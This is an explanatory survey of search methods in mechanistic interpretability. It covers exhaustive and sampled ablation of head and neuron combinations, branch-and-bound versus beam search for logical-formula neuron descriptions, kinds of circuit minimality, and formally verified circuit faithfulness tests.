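Published enumerations in transformers seem scarce, and they mostly cover small groups that researchers chose in advance. The most complete example is in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, which scores all 1,024 subsets of ten heads from the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. Scoring them on five sets of 30 prompts took about 21 minutes on one CPU.

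Scoring every subset shows the effect of each head in all 512 combinations of the other nine. Restoring head 10.0 while the other nine are ablated lowers the logit difference by 0.24, so testing heads one at a time would make it look useless or harmful. But in its most favourable combination, restoring it raises the logit difference by 0.78. Heads 9.9 and 4.11 also slightly lower the logit difference when restored alone, but raise it by 0.53 and 0.44 in their most favourable combinations.

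These figures depend on which heads are in the group. Restoring head 8.6 on its own raises the logit difference by 0.47 in the ten-head analysis, but by 0.02 when the study extends its method to 26 heads. The study reports a full enumeration only for the ten heads. At the same speed, scoring every subset of 26 heads on one set of prompts would take about six months.

Small sets take much less time to score. The same CPU could score every pair of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on one set of prompts in about 42 minutes, and every triple in about 33 hours. Computing time alone therefore doesn't explain why such enumerations are rare, at least for small models.

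Some studies test every pair between chosen groups. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* pairs each of the four "S-inhibition" heads, which help suppress the wrong name, with each of nine heads that mostly act earlier in the circuit. In all 36 pairs, ablating one head reduced the effect of the other. The paper also reports that head 10.2, one of the backups, had an effect of 0.05 in the intact network but 0.31 once the name-movers were ablated.

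Single ablations can also exaggerate a component's importance. In *Structure is not mechanism*, Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) studied rows of MLP weights. Each row produces one of the numbers that an MLP adds to the residual stream. They tested every pair among three rows in one layer of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model. The table shows how much each ablation increased the model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text.

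| Rows ablated | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| 227 | 698.9% |
| 161 | 287.2% |
| 749 | 2.2% |
| 227 and 161 | 866.6% |
| 227 and 749 | 772.9% |
| 161 and 749 | 2.1% |

Row 161 seems indispensable when tested alone, but removing it does almost no damage if row 749 is removed too. Tzanakakis and colleagues reproduced the measurements with separately written code, but they don't know the mechanism behind the cancellation. The layer's 2,048 rows form about 2.1 million pairs, so three tests aren't enough to tell how common such cancellations are.

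Most other studies of joint effects also choose which combinations to test. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) examines sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It tests 96 heads one at a time, then selected pairs and groups. Ablating its six priority heads together did only 17% to 24% of the damage expected from their separate effects.

Ablating even a few triples can take hours. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* tested eight groups of three features, with 200 cells for each ablation. This took 6.5 hours, or about six minutes per condition, counting the unablated baselines as conditions. At that rate, ablating every triple from 100 features would take nearly two years.

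Scoring combinations without ablation makes it possible to search much longer lists of features. *PolySAE* (2026) takes 10,000 features, which form about 50 million pairs, and measures each pair's strength from the weights of a sparse autoencoder with added interaction terms. Some pairs have strong weights even though their features rarely occur together. The weights determine how the autoencoder reconstructs activations, but they don't measure a pair's effect on the network's output.

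Another way to save time is to score a random sample of combinations and fit a formula to the scores. Tzanakakis and colleagues did this with ten rows in DNABERT-2, a transformer trained on DNA. Ablating two of the rows separately increased the loss by 0.022 and 0.006, but ablating them together increased it by 2.04. A formula fitted to other combinations of the ten rows also ranked this pair's interaction as the strongest among all 45 pairs. For that analysis, the researchers measured 118 of the 1,013 possible combinations of two or more rows.

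Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, scored a much smaller fraction of the combinations. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active autoencoder features and scored 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets, using 256 to fit their formulas and 128 to test them. A formula that only added up single effects ranked the test subsets well, with an average rank correlation of 0.978, where 1 is a perfect match. Including pairs raised this to 0.996 and improved the ranking in all 18 pairings of model and task. This method requires far less scoring than an exhaustive search, but it can compare a formula's choice only with the best of the 128 test subsets. The best of all 65,536 subsets has less than a 1% chance of being among the 384 scored.

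## Proving the best combination without scoring them all

A search can leave most combinations unscored and still prove that none of them beats its answer. It needs a way to calculate an upper bound on the scores in a large group of combinations. If it has already found a combination that scores above that bound, it can discard the whole group.

### Branch and bound

*Branch and bound* applies this idea step by step. The search builds combinations one component at a time, so each partial combination defines a *branch*, the set of all combinations that complete it. For each branch, the search calculates an *upper bound*, a value that no completion's score can exceed. It keeps the best score found so far and drops any branch whose upper bound is no higher.

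In the six-component example, the values run from 5 for a down to 0 for e and f, which earn an extra 12 together. The 15 pairs fall into five branches according to their alphabetically first member:

| First member | Pairs in the branch | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 5 + 4 = 9 |
| b | 4 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| c | 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| d | 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 |
| e | 1 | 0 + 0 + 12 = 12 |

A search that takes the branches in alphabetical order first scores the five pairs that contain a. The best of them, {a, b}, scores 9. The search can then skip the next three branches and score {e, f}, so it scores six pairs instead of 15. *Best-first search* always opens the branch with the highest upper bound, so it starts with e, finds that {e, f} scores 12 and stops. It doesn't have to score any pair that contains a, because no such pair can score more than 9.

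Upper bounds are useful even if the researcher has to stop early. If the alphabetical search stopped after its first five pairs, its best score would be 9 and the highest remaining upper bound would be 12, so the optimality gap would be at most 3.

These bounds are tight because we know that only e and f earn the bonus. Suppose we knew only that any pair might earn up to 12 extra points. The upper bounds of the first four branches would rise to 21, 19, 17 and 14, and a best-first search would score all 15 pairs, with {e, f} last. Branch and bound finds the best combination if its bounds are correct, but with loose bounds it turns into exhaustive search.

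When a score comes from running the network, researchers often have no reliable bound. Ablating more components does not always do more damage, so the damage from a large set may not be an upper bound for the smaller sets inside it. In GPT-2 small, for example, ablating all 144 heads does less damage than ablating only the 26 in the indirect-object circuit. A search that used the damage from all 144 as its upper bound could discard the more damaging set of 26.

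Branch and bound works better for scores with a known formula, such as the fit of some linear probes. The most developed example in interpretability is the overlap between a neuron's firing and a logical formula over labelled concepts. Searches for the smallest circuit can use a different kind of bound, based on groups of components where every valid circuit must include at least one component from each group.

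### Describing neurons with formulas

These formulas extend Network Dissection, a method from 2017 that labels each neuron with the single concept that has the highest intersection over union (IoU). There are only about a thousand concepts, so a program can easily score them all. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) joined concepts with AND, OR and NOT to produce descriptions such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They could not score every formula, so they used beam search.

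Their beam search starts from the ten best single concepts. At each step, it joins every formula it has kept to every other concept with every connective, then keeps the ten best results. It stops when the formulas reach a length limit.

Mu and Andreas applied the method to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image network trained to recognise types of scene. Each neuron has a separate activation for each region of an image, so a program can compare its activation map with a map of labelled objects. Raising the maximum formula length from one concept to ten increased the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. Network Dissection labels one neuron "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula for the same neuron has an IoU of 0.17 and covers pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields, but not football fields.

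Mu and Andreas also inspected the formulas for 128 neurons by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% fired for at least some unrelated concepts.

Part of the rise in IoU is automatic, because a limit of ten concepts also allows every formula of up to three, so the best score can't fall. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) warns that longer formulas can raise IoU artificially and recommends reporting several other measures alongside it. Mu and Andreas found that, in a network that compares pairs of sentences, IoU was still rising past 30 concepts.

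### Why beam search misses better formulas

Beam search discards partial combinations based on their current scores, regardless of how high they could score with more components. In the six-component example, a beam of width four keeps a, b, c and d, and returns {a, b}. A beam of width five also keeps either e or f, which is enough to find {e, f}.

La Rosa and Gilpin found the same problem in a trained ResNet. For one neuron, the best formula of up to three concepts is "(table OR chair) AND dining room", with an IoU of 0.051. A beam search that kept five formulas at each step returned "(table AND dining room) OR lamp", with an IoU of 0.045. The search must have dropped "table OR chair" after its second step, or it would have found the better formula. "Table OR chair" covers tables and chairs in every kind of room, and only the third concept removes the ones outside dining rooms.

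Upper bounds can make beam search faster without solving this problem. La Rosa and colleagues calculated an upper bound on each candidate's IoU from the largest rectangle that fits inside a labelled region and the smallest one that surrounds it. These rectangles limit how much two concepts can overlap, so the search can skip the exact score of any candidate that cannot enter the beam. But it still starts each step from the same few formulas, so it returns the same answer as a plain beam search, and its guarantee covers only what the beam can reach.

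### Bounding the overlap

La Rosa and Gilpin describe their method, which they published in November 2025 and revised in May 2026, as the first to guarantee the best formula in the whole space. It relies on three assumptions, which they say earlier work had already made implicitly:

- No concept appears twice in a formula.
- Formulas grow by one concept at a time. This allows "(A OR B) AND C" but not "(A AND B) OR (C AND D)".
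- A connective never makes a formula true at a place where both of its parts are false. OR, AND and AND NOT all meet this condition. "If A then B" does not, because it is true wherever A and B are both false.

A place here is one pixel of one image. If *hits* are the places where the formula is true and the neuron fires, and *extras* are the places where the formula is true but the neuron doesn't fire, then

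IoU = hits / (places where the neuron fires + extras).

Because the number of places where the neuron fires is fixed, the search can compute an upper bound on the IoU from only the largest possible number of hits and the smallest possible number of extras.

La Rosa and Gilpin divide the labelled places into *unique* places, which have exactly one label, and *common* places, which have several. A pixel labelled "table", "white" and "dining room" is a common place. Two different concepts can't share a unique place, so simple arithmetic gives the exact effect of each connective there: OR adds their hits together, AND leaves none, and AND NOT keeps all the hits of the formula on its left.

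At common places, the result depends on how much the concepts overlap, which the separate counts don't reveal. They do set limits, though. Suppose that the neuron fires at 60 common places, where a formula has 30 hits and a new concept has 40:

| Connective | Fewest possible common hits | Most possible common hits |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 40, if the concept covers all of the formula's hits | 60, because the neuron fires at only 60 |
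| AND | 30 + 40 − 60 = 10 | 30 |
| AND NOT | 0, if the concept covers all of the formula's hits | 60 − 40 = 20 |

The same reasoning gives limits for the extras. The program records in advance which pairs of concepts never share a place, so it can calculate the common counts for those pairs exactly too.

To discard a whole branch, the search also has to allow for concepts it hasn't chosen yet. Suppose a neuron fires at 100 places. Concept A covers 40 of them and 60 others, so its IoU is 40/160 = 0.25. The search has already found a formula that scores 0.42 and may add one more concept to A.

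- With OR, the extras can't disappear. If no concept can add more than 20 hits, the upper bound is 60/160 = 0.375.
- With AND, the hits can't increase. At best, the new concept keeps all 40 and removes all 60 extras, which gives 40/100 = 0.40.
- With AND NOT, the hits can't increase either, so the upper bound is again at most 0.40.

All three are below 0.42, so the search can discard every two-concept formula that starts with A, whatever the second concept is.

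The result changes if the search may add two more concepts, because it could use OR to gain hits and then AND to remove extras. Even if the total gain in hits is still at most 20, the upper bound is now 60/100 = 0.60. The search therefore can't discard the branch and has to extend A with particular concepts and calculate new bounds for each result.

The limit on extra hits is often higher than necessary. For each image, the program takes the largest number of hits that any concept has in that image, and it adds up these maximums over all the images. The best concept might be "bed" in one image and "pool table" in the next, so there may be no single concept that reaches the total. The upper bound is still valid, but it is looser.

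### The search

La Rosa and Gilpin use these bounds in a best-first search:

1. Count the hits and extras of every concept.
2. Calculate an upper and a lower bound for each branch. Discard every branch whose upper bound is below the highest lower bound found anywhere.
3. Take the branch with the highest upper bound. If this bound came from totals over the whole dataset, recalculate it image by image and put the branch back in the queue.
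4. If the formula can still grow, extend it with every allowed concept and connective, and calculate bounds for the new branches.
5. If the formula is complete, calculate its exact IoU. Use the exact counts to correct the bounds of other formulas that begin in the same way.
6. Continue until the queue is empty.

The lower bounds let the search discard branches before it has calculated the exact IoU of any formula. La Rosa and Gilpin say that without these bounds, the queue could only grow, and the search would have to explore each branch fully to remove it.

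Dataset totals are quick to compare but can greatly overestimate how many hits a combination could keep. Suppose a formula has ten hits in one image and none in another, while a new concept has none in the first and ten in the second. Based on the totals, joining them with AND could keep ten hits, but counting image by image shows that it keeps none. The search therefore uses totals to make a first estimate for each branch and does the slower image-by-image calculation only for branches that reach the front of the queue.

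The corrections in the fifth step also save work. Late in the search, the queue contains many formulas that differ only in their last concept, such as "(A AND B) OR C" and "(A AND B) OR D". Their bounds may all share the same overestimate of "A AND B", so an exact count for one formula corrects the bounds for the others. This updates 2,000 to 3,000 formulas per neuron on average.

An upper bound is never lower than the best score in its branch, so a discarded branch can't contain a better formula than the one the search returns. Because the search opens or discards every branch before it stops, the formula it returns has the highest possible score for the chosen images, concepts, activation threshold and length limit. That formula may still describe the neuron badly if the neuron responds to something that nobody has labelled.

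### Running times

La Rosa and Gilpin tested the method on 50 randomly chosen neurons from a late layer of ResNet-18, with formulas of up to three concepts and a beam width of five. They used three sets of labelled images: Cityscapes, with 25 concepts, their version of ADE20K, with 847, and Broden, with 1,198. Labels frequently overlap in Broden but never in the other two. The table gives the average time per neuron on one graphics card.

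| Search | Cityscapes | ADE20K | Broden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed best formula | 0.08 s | 91 s | 5,768 s |
| Plain beam | 2.8 s | 450 s | 5,929 s |
| Beam guided by rectangles | 10 s | 38 s | 102 s |
| Beam guided by the new bounds | 0.17 s | 12 s | 123 s |

The guaranteed search is fast on the first two sets because their labels don't overlap. Joining two labels with AND therefore gives an empty map, and AND NOT leaves the first label unchanged, so the program can calculate each formula's hits and extras from the counts alone. It needed to compare the full maps for only one formula per neuron.

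On Broden, the guaranteed search calculated bounds for about 128 million candidate formulas per neuron, but an exact IoU for an average of only 47. Plain beam search calculated nearly 54,000 exact IoUs, each of which requires a comparison over the whole dataset. This is why the two took about the same time, even though beam search covered far fewer formulas. On two other image networks, the guaranteed search was slower than beam search, taking 6,949 seconds against 6,673 on AlexNet and 7,699 against 6,556 on DenseNet161.

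On Broden, the guided beams are about 50 times as fast as the guaranteed search. Running all 512 neurons in the ResNet layer on one graphics card would take about 34 days with the guaranteed search and between 15 and 18 hours with either guided beam.

Exhaustive search would take much longer than the guaranteed search, which took 96 minutes, but probably less than the 400 million hours La Rosa and Gilpin estimate at an optimistic 5 milliseconds per formula. They seem to have multiplied the time per formula by their count of 2.8 × 10^14 separate operations, rather than by the number of formulas. By their own counting rule, Broden gives about 15 billion formulas of up to three concepts, which would take about 21,000 hours, or two and a half years, per neuron. At the speed of their plain beam search, about 0.11 seconds per formula, it would take about 54 years.

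### How often beam search misses, and by how much

Because La Rosa and Gilpin knew the best formulas, they could measure how often beam search fails to find them. On Broden, the two methods gave different answers for 9% to 39% of neurons, depending on the network. The averages in the table cover only these neurons.

| Network | Different answers | Lower-scoring beam answers | Average IoU, beam | Average IoU, best |
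|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | about 7% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | about 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet161 | 39% | about 28% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The second and third columns differ because La Rosa and Gilpin count some ties as "non-optimal". In one tie, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while the guaranteed search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". No image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room, so the two formulas cover the same places and have the same IoU. La Rosa and Gilpin reasonably prefer the second because the first suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, and the dataset has no images that could confirm this.

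Most of the other differences are in the concepts themselves, which are often joined by AND or AND NOT. In a smaller group, beam search found the right concepts but combined them in the wrong way. For one neuron, it returned "(table OR sink) AND white", which has an IoU of 0.036, while "(white AND table) OR sink" has an IoU of 0.040.

The failures also occur when the comparison includes more than the highest activations. When La Rosa and Gilpin repeated it for 50 DenseNet neurons with a broader range of activations, the answers differed for 33% of the neurons, and only 6% of those differences were ties.

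The gaps are small on average. The ResNet gap of 0.004 is about a tenth of what Mu and Andreas gained by extending their formulas from one concept to ten. A researcher who only wants to know how well formulas fit a whole layer would lose little by using beam search.

A researcher who wants to know what a particular neuron responds to could lose more, because two formulas with similar scores may describe very different things. These are three of La Rosa and Gilpin's ResNet examples:

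| Beam answer | IoU | Best formula | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (interior balcony OR indoor control tower) OR home dinette | 0.0875 | (table AND dining room) OR interior balcony | 0.1001 |
| (bed AND NOT black) OR pillow | 0.0435 | (pillow OR pool table) OR swimming pool | 0.0466 |
| (butcher's shop OR rubble) OR meat | 0.0687 | (pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop | 0.0691 |

In the first example, the guaranteed search clearly improves on the beam search's formula, replacing two of its three concepts. In the last, the two formulas' scores differ by only 0.0004, and a slightly different set of images might reverse their order. The beam search's formula is also arguably the more natural description, since butcher's shops contain meat. The guarantee shows which formula has the higher IoU on these images, but such a small lead is weak evidence that the neuron detects pink mountains.

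The scores are also low. The best DenseNet formulas in the comparison have an average IoU of 0.041, which means that the neuron and the formula overlap on about 4% of the places that either covers. La Rosa and Gilpin treat neurons below 0.04 as uninterpretable, so many of these formulas are close to the point where, under their rule, it would no longer matter which one is best.

### Where the guaranteed search slows down

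Long formulas are hard to search because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length limit, while the upper bounds become looser. La Rosa and Gilpin say that the estimate of what further concepts might add dominates the search. Many branches therefore look almost equally promising, and the search has to work through most of the shorter formulas before it can rule out longer ones. Their main tests stop at three concepts, whereas Mu and Andreas used ten for most of their analysis of images. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest calculating a separate estimate for each formula, which would be tighter but would take more computation.

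The search is slow for a different reason when a neuron matches no formula well. If thousands of formulas score about the same, the search can use the best score so far to discard only a few branches. La Rosa and Gilpin think that optimality matters little for such neurons. They suggest running beam search first and saving the guaranteed search for neurons that appear interpretable.

The method also slows down when few places have exactly one label. In Mu and Andreas's language test, a place is a whole pair of sentences. Its labels include the common words and parts of speech in each sentence, so a typical pair has many labels. This makes almost every count a range instead of an exact number, so the search can't easily distinguish one branch from another.

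Researchers would have to derive and prove new bounds for new connectives. If a connective breaks the third assumption, the formula for IoU in terms of hits and extras may no longer hold, in which case the guarantee fails too.

### Combining beam search with a guarantee

La Rosa and Gilpin propose switching to beam search when the queue grows too large, then using its answer to start and guide the guaranteed search. That answer is a formula with a known score, so the guaranteed search can immediately discard every branch whose upper bound is lower. The formula that scored 0.42 in the earlier example could have come from a beam search. On Broden, a guided beam search would add only about 2% to the running time.

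La Rosa and Gilpin did not test this idea, and it may save less time than it seems. A best-first search opens the branches with the highest upper bounds first, so it would rarely open one below the beam's score anyway. A good starting score would mainly save memory by keeping the queue short. The search would still have to open every branch whose upper bound is above the true best score, and only tighter bounds can reduce the number of those branches.

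Another option is a wider beam, which would keep more formulas like "table OR chair" that score badly until the search adds a third concept. On ADE20K, widening the beam from five formulas to 20 raised the time per neuron from 0.17 to 0.20 minutes with La Rosa and Gilpin's bounds, and from 0.62 to 2.84 minutes with the rectangles. But these tests measured running time on labels that don't overlap, so it is unclear how many of the formulas missed on Broden a wider beam would find.

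Combining the methods could be most useful when the guaranteed search is too slow to finish. Suppose beam search finds a formula with an IoU of 0.073, and the guaranteed search runs until the highest remaining upper bound is 0.080. The researcher can then stop, knowing that no formula in the space scores more than 0.007 higher. Beam search alone can't provide this limit unless its beam is wide enough to keep every formula.

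## Finding circuits that provably cannot be made smaller

A search for formulas limits their length and looks for the highest score. Researchers who study circuits often instead set a required level of faithfulness and look for the smallest circuit that reaches it, because a circuit with fewer components is usually easier to understand. For example, they might require the circuit's output for the right answer to stay within 2 of the full network's.

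"Smallest" can mean several things. A circuit can be several times as large as necessary even if removing any one component makes it fail the test.

### Greedy removal

The best-known automatic method is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced to replace long series of patching experiments by hand. It works as follows:

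1. Start with the full network and choose a threshold τ.
2. Go through the units in order, from the output back to the input.
3. For each edge into a unit, replace the activation it carries with the one from a corrupted prompt. Measure how much this raises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the full network's output.
4. If the rise is below τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, put it back.

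Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already identified all 68 by hand.

This is good evidence that the 68 edges matter, but it doesn't prove that no smaller circuit would work. The result can depend on the order in which ACDC tests the edges, as Conmy and colleagues found on one task. The threshold also applies to each removal separately, so a thousand removals that each raise the divergence by 0.009 would all pass a threshold of 0.01 but together raise it by 9.

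Researchers still use greedy searches of this kind, sometimes with an explicit warning. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained small transformers to find a given digit of a number in another base. They worked backwards from the output, blocking one attention route at a time and keeping the routes that clearly reduced accuracy when blocked. On average, the circuits kept 28.33% of the candidate routes and answered 93.40% of test questions correctly, compared with 99.83% for the full networks.

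Three separately trained networks gave almost the same circuit, with 17 of 18 routes in common. Darade and Thorat still describe their circuit as sufficient but not necessarily minimal or unique. They are right to be cautious, because a search can keep the same unnecessary routes every time. It can also drop routes that the circuit needs. Darade and Thorat blocked each route while leaving the others intact, so two routes that can substitute for each other could both have seemed unnecessary.

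### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four kinds of minimality and illustrate them with a toy network. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, which are each 0 or 1, and six components:

- v1 copies x2.
- v2 and v3 both copy x1.
- v4 and v5 both compute x1 XOR x2.
- v6 is always 0.

The output is the XOR of all six, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Two identical components cancel out, so v2 cancels v3 and v4 cancels v5, and the network outputs x2. A circuit passes the test if it also outputs x2 for all four inputs.

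Of the 64 possible circuits, 16 pass. Eight of them contain v1 and either both or neither of v2 and v3, and likewise for v4 and v5. The other eight leave out v1 and contain exactly one of v2 and v3 and exactly one of v4 and v5, which works because x1 XOR (x1 XOR x2) equals x2. Including v6 doesn't affect whether a circuit passes. The table shows how many of the 16 meet each definition.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement, besides passing the test | Example | Circuits that qualify |
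|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | It has at least one component whose removal makes it fail | all six components | 16 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component makes it fail | {v1, v2, v3} | 8 |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside it passes | {v2, v4} | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal | No passing circuit anywhere has fewer components | {v1} | 1 |

The circuit {v1, v2, v3} is locally minimal because removing v2 alone leaves nothing to cancel v3's effect. It is not subset-minimal, because the circuit still works when v2 and v3 are removed together. The circuit {v2, v4} is subset-minimal because neither component works alone, but it is twice as large as {v1}.

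Hadad and colleagues use {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} as their example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal. By their own definition it is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five changes the output. The example shows how weak local minimality can be. A greedy search that starts from the full network always removes v6 and keeps the other five, whatever order it follows, although v1 alone would be enough.

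The gap can be much larger. Hadad and colleagues describe an infinite family of networks with more and more pairs of neurons that cancel each other out. Greedy removal keeps every pair, although the network would compute the same thing without any of them.

Published checks of minimality often test one component at a time. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that fit formulas to data, patches everything outside a circuit, then patches each component inside it in turn. The circuit counts as minimal if every such patch lowers performance by at least a set amount. The five-component XOR circuit would pass a check like this.

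### How many tests each kind needs

A quasi-minimal circuit takes very few tests to find. The search puts the n components in a list and removes the first half. If the rest passes, it removes more of the list, and if not, it removes less. By halving the uncertain part each time, it reaches a point where the remaining circuit passes but would fail without the next component on the list. This takes about log₂ n tests. (Each test has to run the network, which is why the total number of steps is closer to n log n.)

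A greedy pass tests each of the n components once. To guarantee local minimality, the search repeats passes until one removes nothing. If each pass removes only one component, this takes about n²/2 tests.

| Procedure | Tests for 34 neurons | Tests for 32,000 edges | Time for 32,000 edges at 10 ms per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 6 | 15 | 0.15 seconds |
| One greedy pass | 34 | 32,000 | 5 minutes |
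| Repeated passes, worst case | 595 | about 512 million | 59 days |

Rows 161 and 749 in SmolLM2, whose effects cancel out, show why a second greedy pass can help. Suppose a circuit is acceptable if it raises the loss by no more than 5%. A greedy pass that starts with row 161 keeps it, because removing it alone raises the loss by far more than 5%. The pass then removes row 749, which makes row 161 unnecessary, but a single pass does not test row 161 again. A second pass would remove it, and so would a first pass that tested row 749 before row 161.

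### When one pass is enough

A test is *monotonic* if adding components to a circuit that passes the test can never make it fail. With a monotonic test, one greedy pass always returns a subset-minimal circuit, so the extra passes are unnecessary.

To see why, suppose the pass returns a circuit C, but a smaller circuit D inside C also passes the test. Pick a component x that is in C but not in D. The search kept x because the circuit it had at that point failed the test without x. But that circuit still contained all of C, so even without x it contained all of D. Since D passes and the test is monotonic, the circuit without x should have passed too. This is a contradiction, so D can't exist.

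Ordinary faithfulness tests are often not monotonic, meaning that a circuit that passes can fail when components are added. In the XOR network, {v1} passes and {v1, v2} fails. SmolLM2 passes without rows 161 and 749 but fails if only row 749 is restored. In GPT-2 small, a circuit without the negative name-mover heads could pass a test that requires a logit difference of at least 3, but fail it when those heads are added.

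Hadad and colleagues propose a test that is monotonic under a stated condition. The circuit must match the full network on every input in some range, whatever activations the left-out components take, provided some input in that range or a wider one could produce those activations. When a component joins the circuit, it takes its real activation. The smaller circuit already had to pass the test with that activation among the possible replacements, so the larger circuit should pass too.

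This argument works only if every mixture of activations from different inputs could also come from a single input. That condition is very demanding because the first layer's activations in a layered network determine the second's, so one image's first layer and another's second layer usually can't occur together. Taken literally, the condition holds only if the second layer stays constant over the whole range. Hadad and colleagues did not check the condition in their experiments, so the proof doesn't establish that their greedy circuits are subset-minimal.

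A researcher can look for violations with little compute by running a second greedy pass. If the pass removes anything, the test is not monotonic, but the test may also not be monotonic when the pass removes nothing, as in the XOR network.

Any test becomes monotonic if it also requires every larger circuit containing the candidate to pass. In the XOR network, this stricter test rejects {v1} because {v1, v2} fails. The smallest circuit that passes is {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5}, so the greedy answer is correct under this test. But for a 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small, checking all the larger circuits would take 2^118 tests, so researchers could only check a sample.

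### Finding the smallest circuit from what breaks it

A subset-minimal circuit can still be larger than necessary, as {v2, v4} is. Hadad and colleagues use a different search to look for the smallest circuit. It starts by finding *blocking sets*, which are sets of components whose removal makes the full network fail the test.

If the test is monotonic, a circuit passes exactly when it contains at least one component from every blocking set:

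- Suppose a circuit contains nothing from some blocking set B. Then it lies inside the network that remains after removing B. That network fails, so by monotonicity the circuit fails too.
- Suppose a circuit fails. Then all the components outside it form a blocking set, because removing them leaves only the failing circuit. The circuit contains nothing from that set.

A *hitting set* for a list of sets contains at least one member of each. The smallest circuit that passes is therefore the smallest hitting set for the full list of blocking sets. Finding the smallest hitting set is NP-complete, but existing solvers often handle it well in practice.

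Suppose a network has four components, and the behaviour survives as long as any two of components 1, 2 and 3 remain. Component 4 has no effect. The blocking sets are {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, plus any larger sets that contain one of these. A circuit must include at least one component from every blocking set. No single component is in all three pairs, but any two of components 1, 2 and 3 include a member of each pair, so the smallest circuits are {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}.

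The search doesn't need the whole list to learn something. Every passing circuit has to hit all the blocking sets, including the ones found so far, so it can't be smaller than the smallest hitting set for those. This gives a lower bound on the size of every passing circuit:

| Blocking sets found so far | A smallest hitting set | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | {1} | 1 |
| {1, 2}, {2, 3} | {2} | 1 |
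| {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {1, 3} | {1, 2} | 2 |

After each step, the search can test the hitting set. The sets {1} and {2} fail, so the search continues. The set {1, 2} passes, and its size equals the lower bound, which proves that no smaller circuit exists.

Greedy search can supply an upper bound on the size of the smallest circuit. If it finds a circuit of 17 components and the lower bound is 15, that circuit is at most two components larger than necessary. If the lower bound is also 17, the two bounds prove that the circuit is as small as possible.

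All of this depends on monotonicity. In the XOR network, removing any one of v1 to v5 makes the full network fail, so the search would list five blocking sets with one component each. The smallest hitting set contains all five components and passes the test, so the search would return it as the smallest circuit, even though v1 passes alone.

### Testing a whole range of inputs

A faithfulness test normally uses a sample of inputs, so a circuit may pass and still fail on almost identical inputs. Suppose a neuron turns on only when a pixel's brightness exceeds 0.50, and adds 300 times the excess to the network's output. If the brightness is 0.49 in the sampled image, the neuron is off and removing it changes nothing. If the brightness rises to 0.51, the neuron adds 3 to the output, and a circuit without it fails a test with a tolerance of 2.

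Hadad and colleagues replace the sample with a proof that covers every input in a range. For each image, they let every pixel vary by up to a small amount ε. They join the full network and the circuit into one network that feeds the same input to both. A program called a *verifier* then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance.

The verifier, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower limits for the activations in each layer and carries them forward to the output. If the limits are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one separately. This is also branch and bound, but the branches divide the network's possible activations on a range of inputs rather than the possible circuits.

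Verification is NP-hard, so some queries run out of time. In the main experiments, Hadad and colleagues allowed 45 seconds of branch and bound for most queries. If the search removes a component only when the verifier certifies the circuit without it, a component whose query times out stays in the circuit. The final circuit is still certified, but it may be larger than necessary, and the minimality proofs no longer strictly apply because they assume that every query gets a correct answer.

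### What verified tests cost

Hadad and colleagues ran the same single greedy pass with sampled tests and with verified tests. They used four small image networks: one each for handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and steering an aircraft on the ground (TaxiNet). The components were neurons in the MNIST network and convolutional filters, which detect local patterns in an image, in the others. Each circuit had to reproduce the network's output on three images, with the left-out components set to zero. The table gives averages over at least 100 circuits per network.

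| Network | Components | Time, sampled | Size, sampled | Sampled circuits that hold over the range | Time, verified | Size, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.23 s | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 19.2 |
| MNIST | 34 | 0.31 s | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 s | 15.8 |
| GTSRB | 48 | 0.11 s | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 s | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 s | 6.8 |

All the verified circuits hold over the range because the method removes a component only if the remaining circuit is certified. The comparison with the sampled circuits is more informative. On CIFAR-10, fewer than half of the sampled circuits held over the range, and the verified circuits had on average fewer than three more filters than the sampled ones.

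Both versions use the same greedy search. The verified version takes 49 minutes longer on CIFAR-10 because it applies a stronger test to each circuit, not because it searches more widely. Its circuit is therefore no more likely to be the smallest one that would pass its test.

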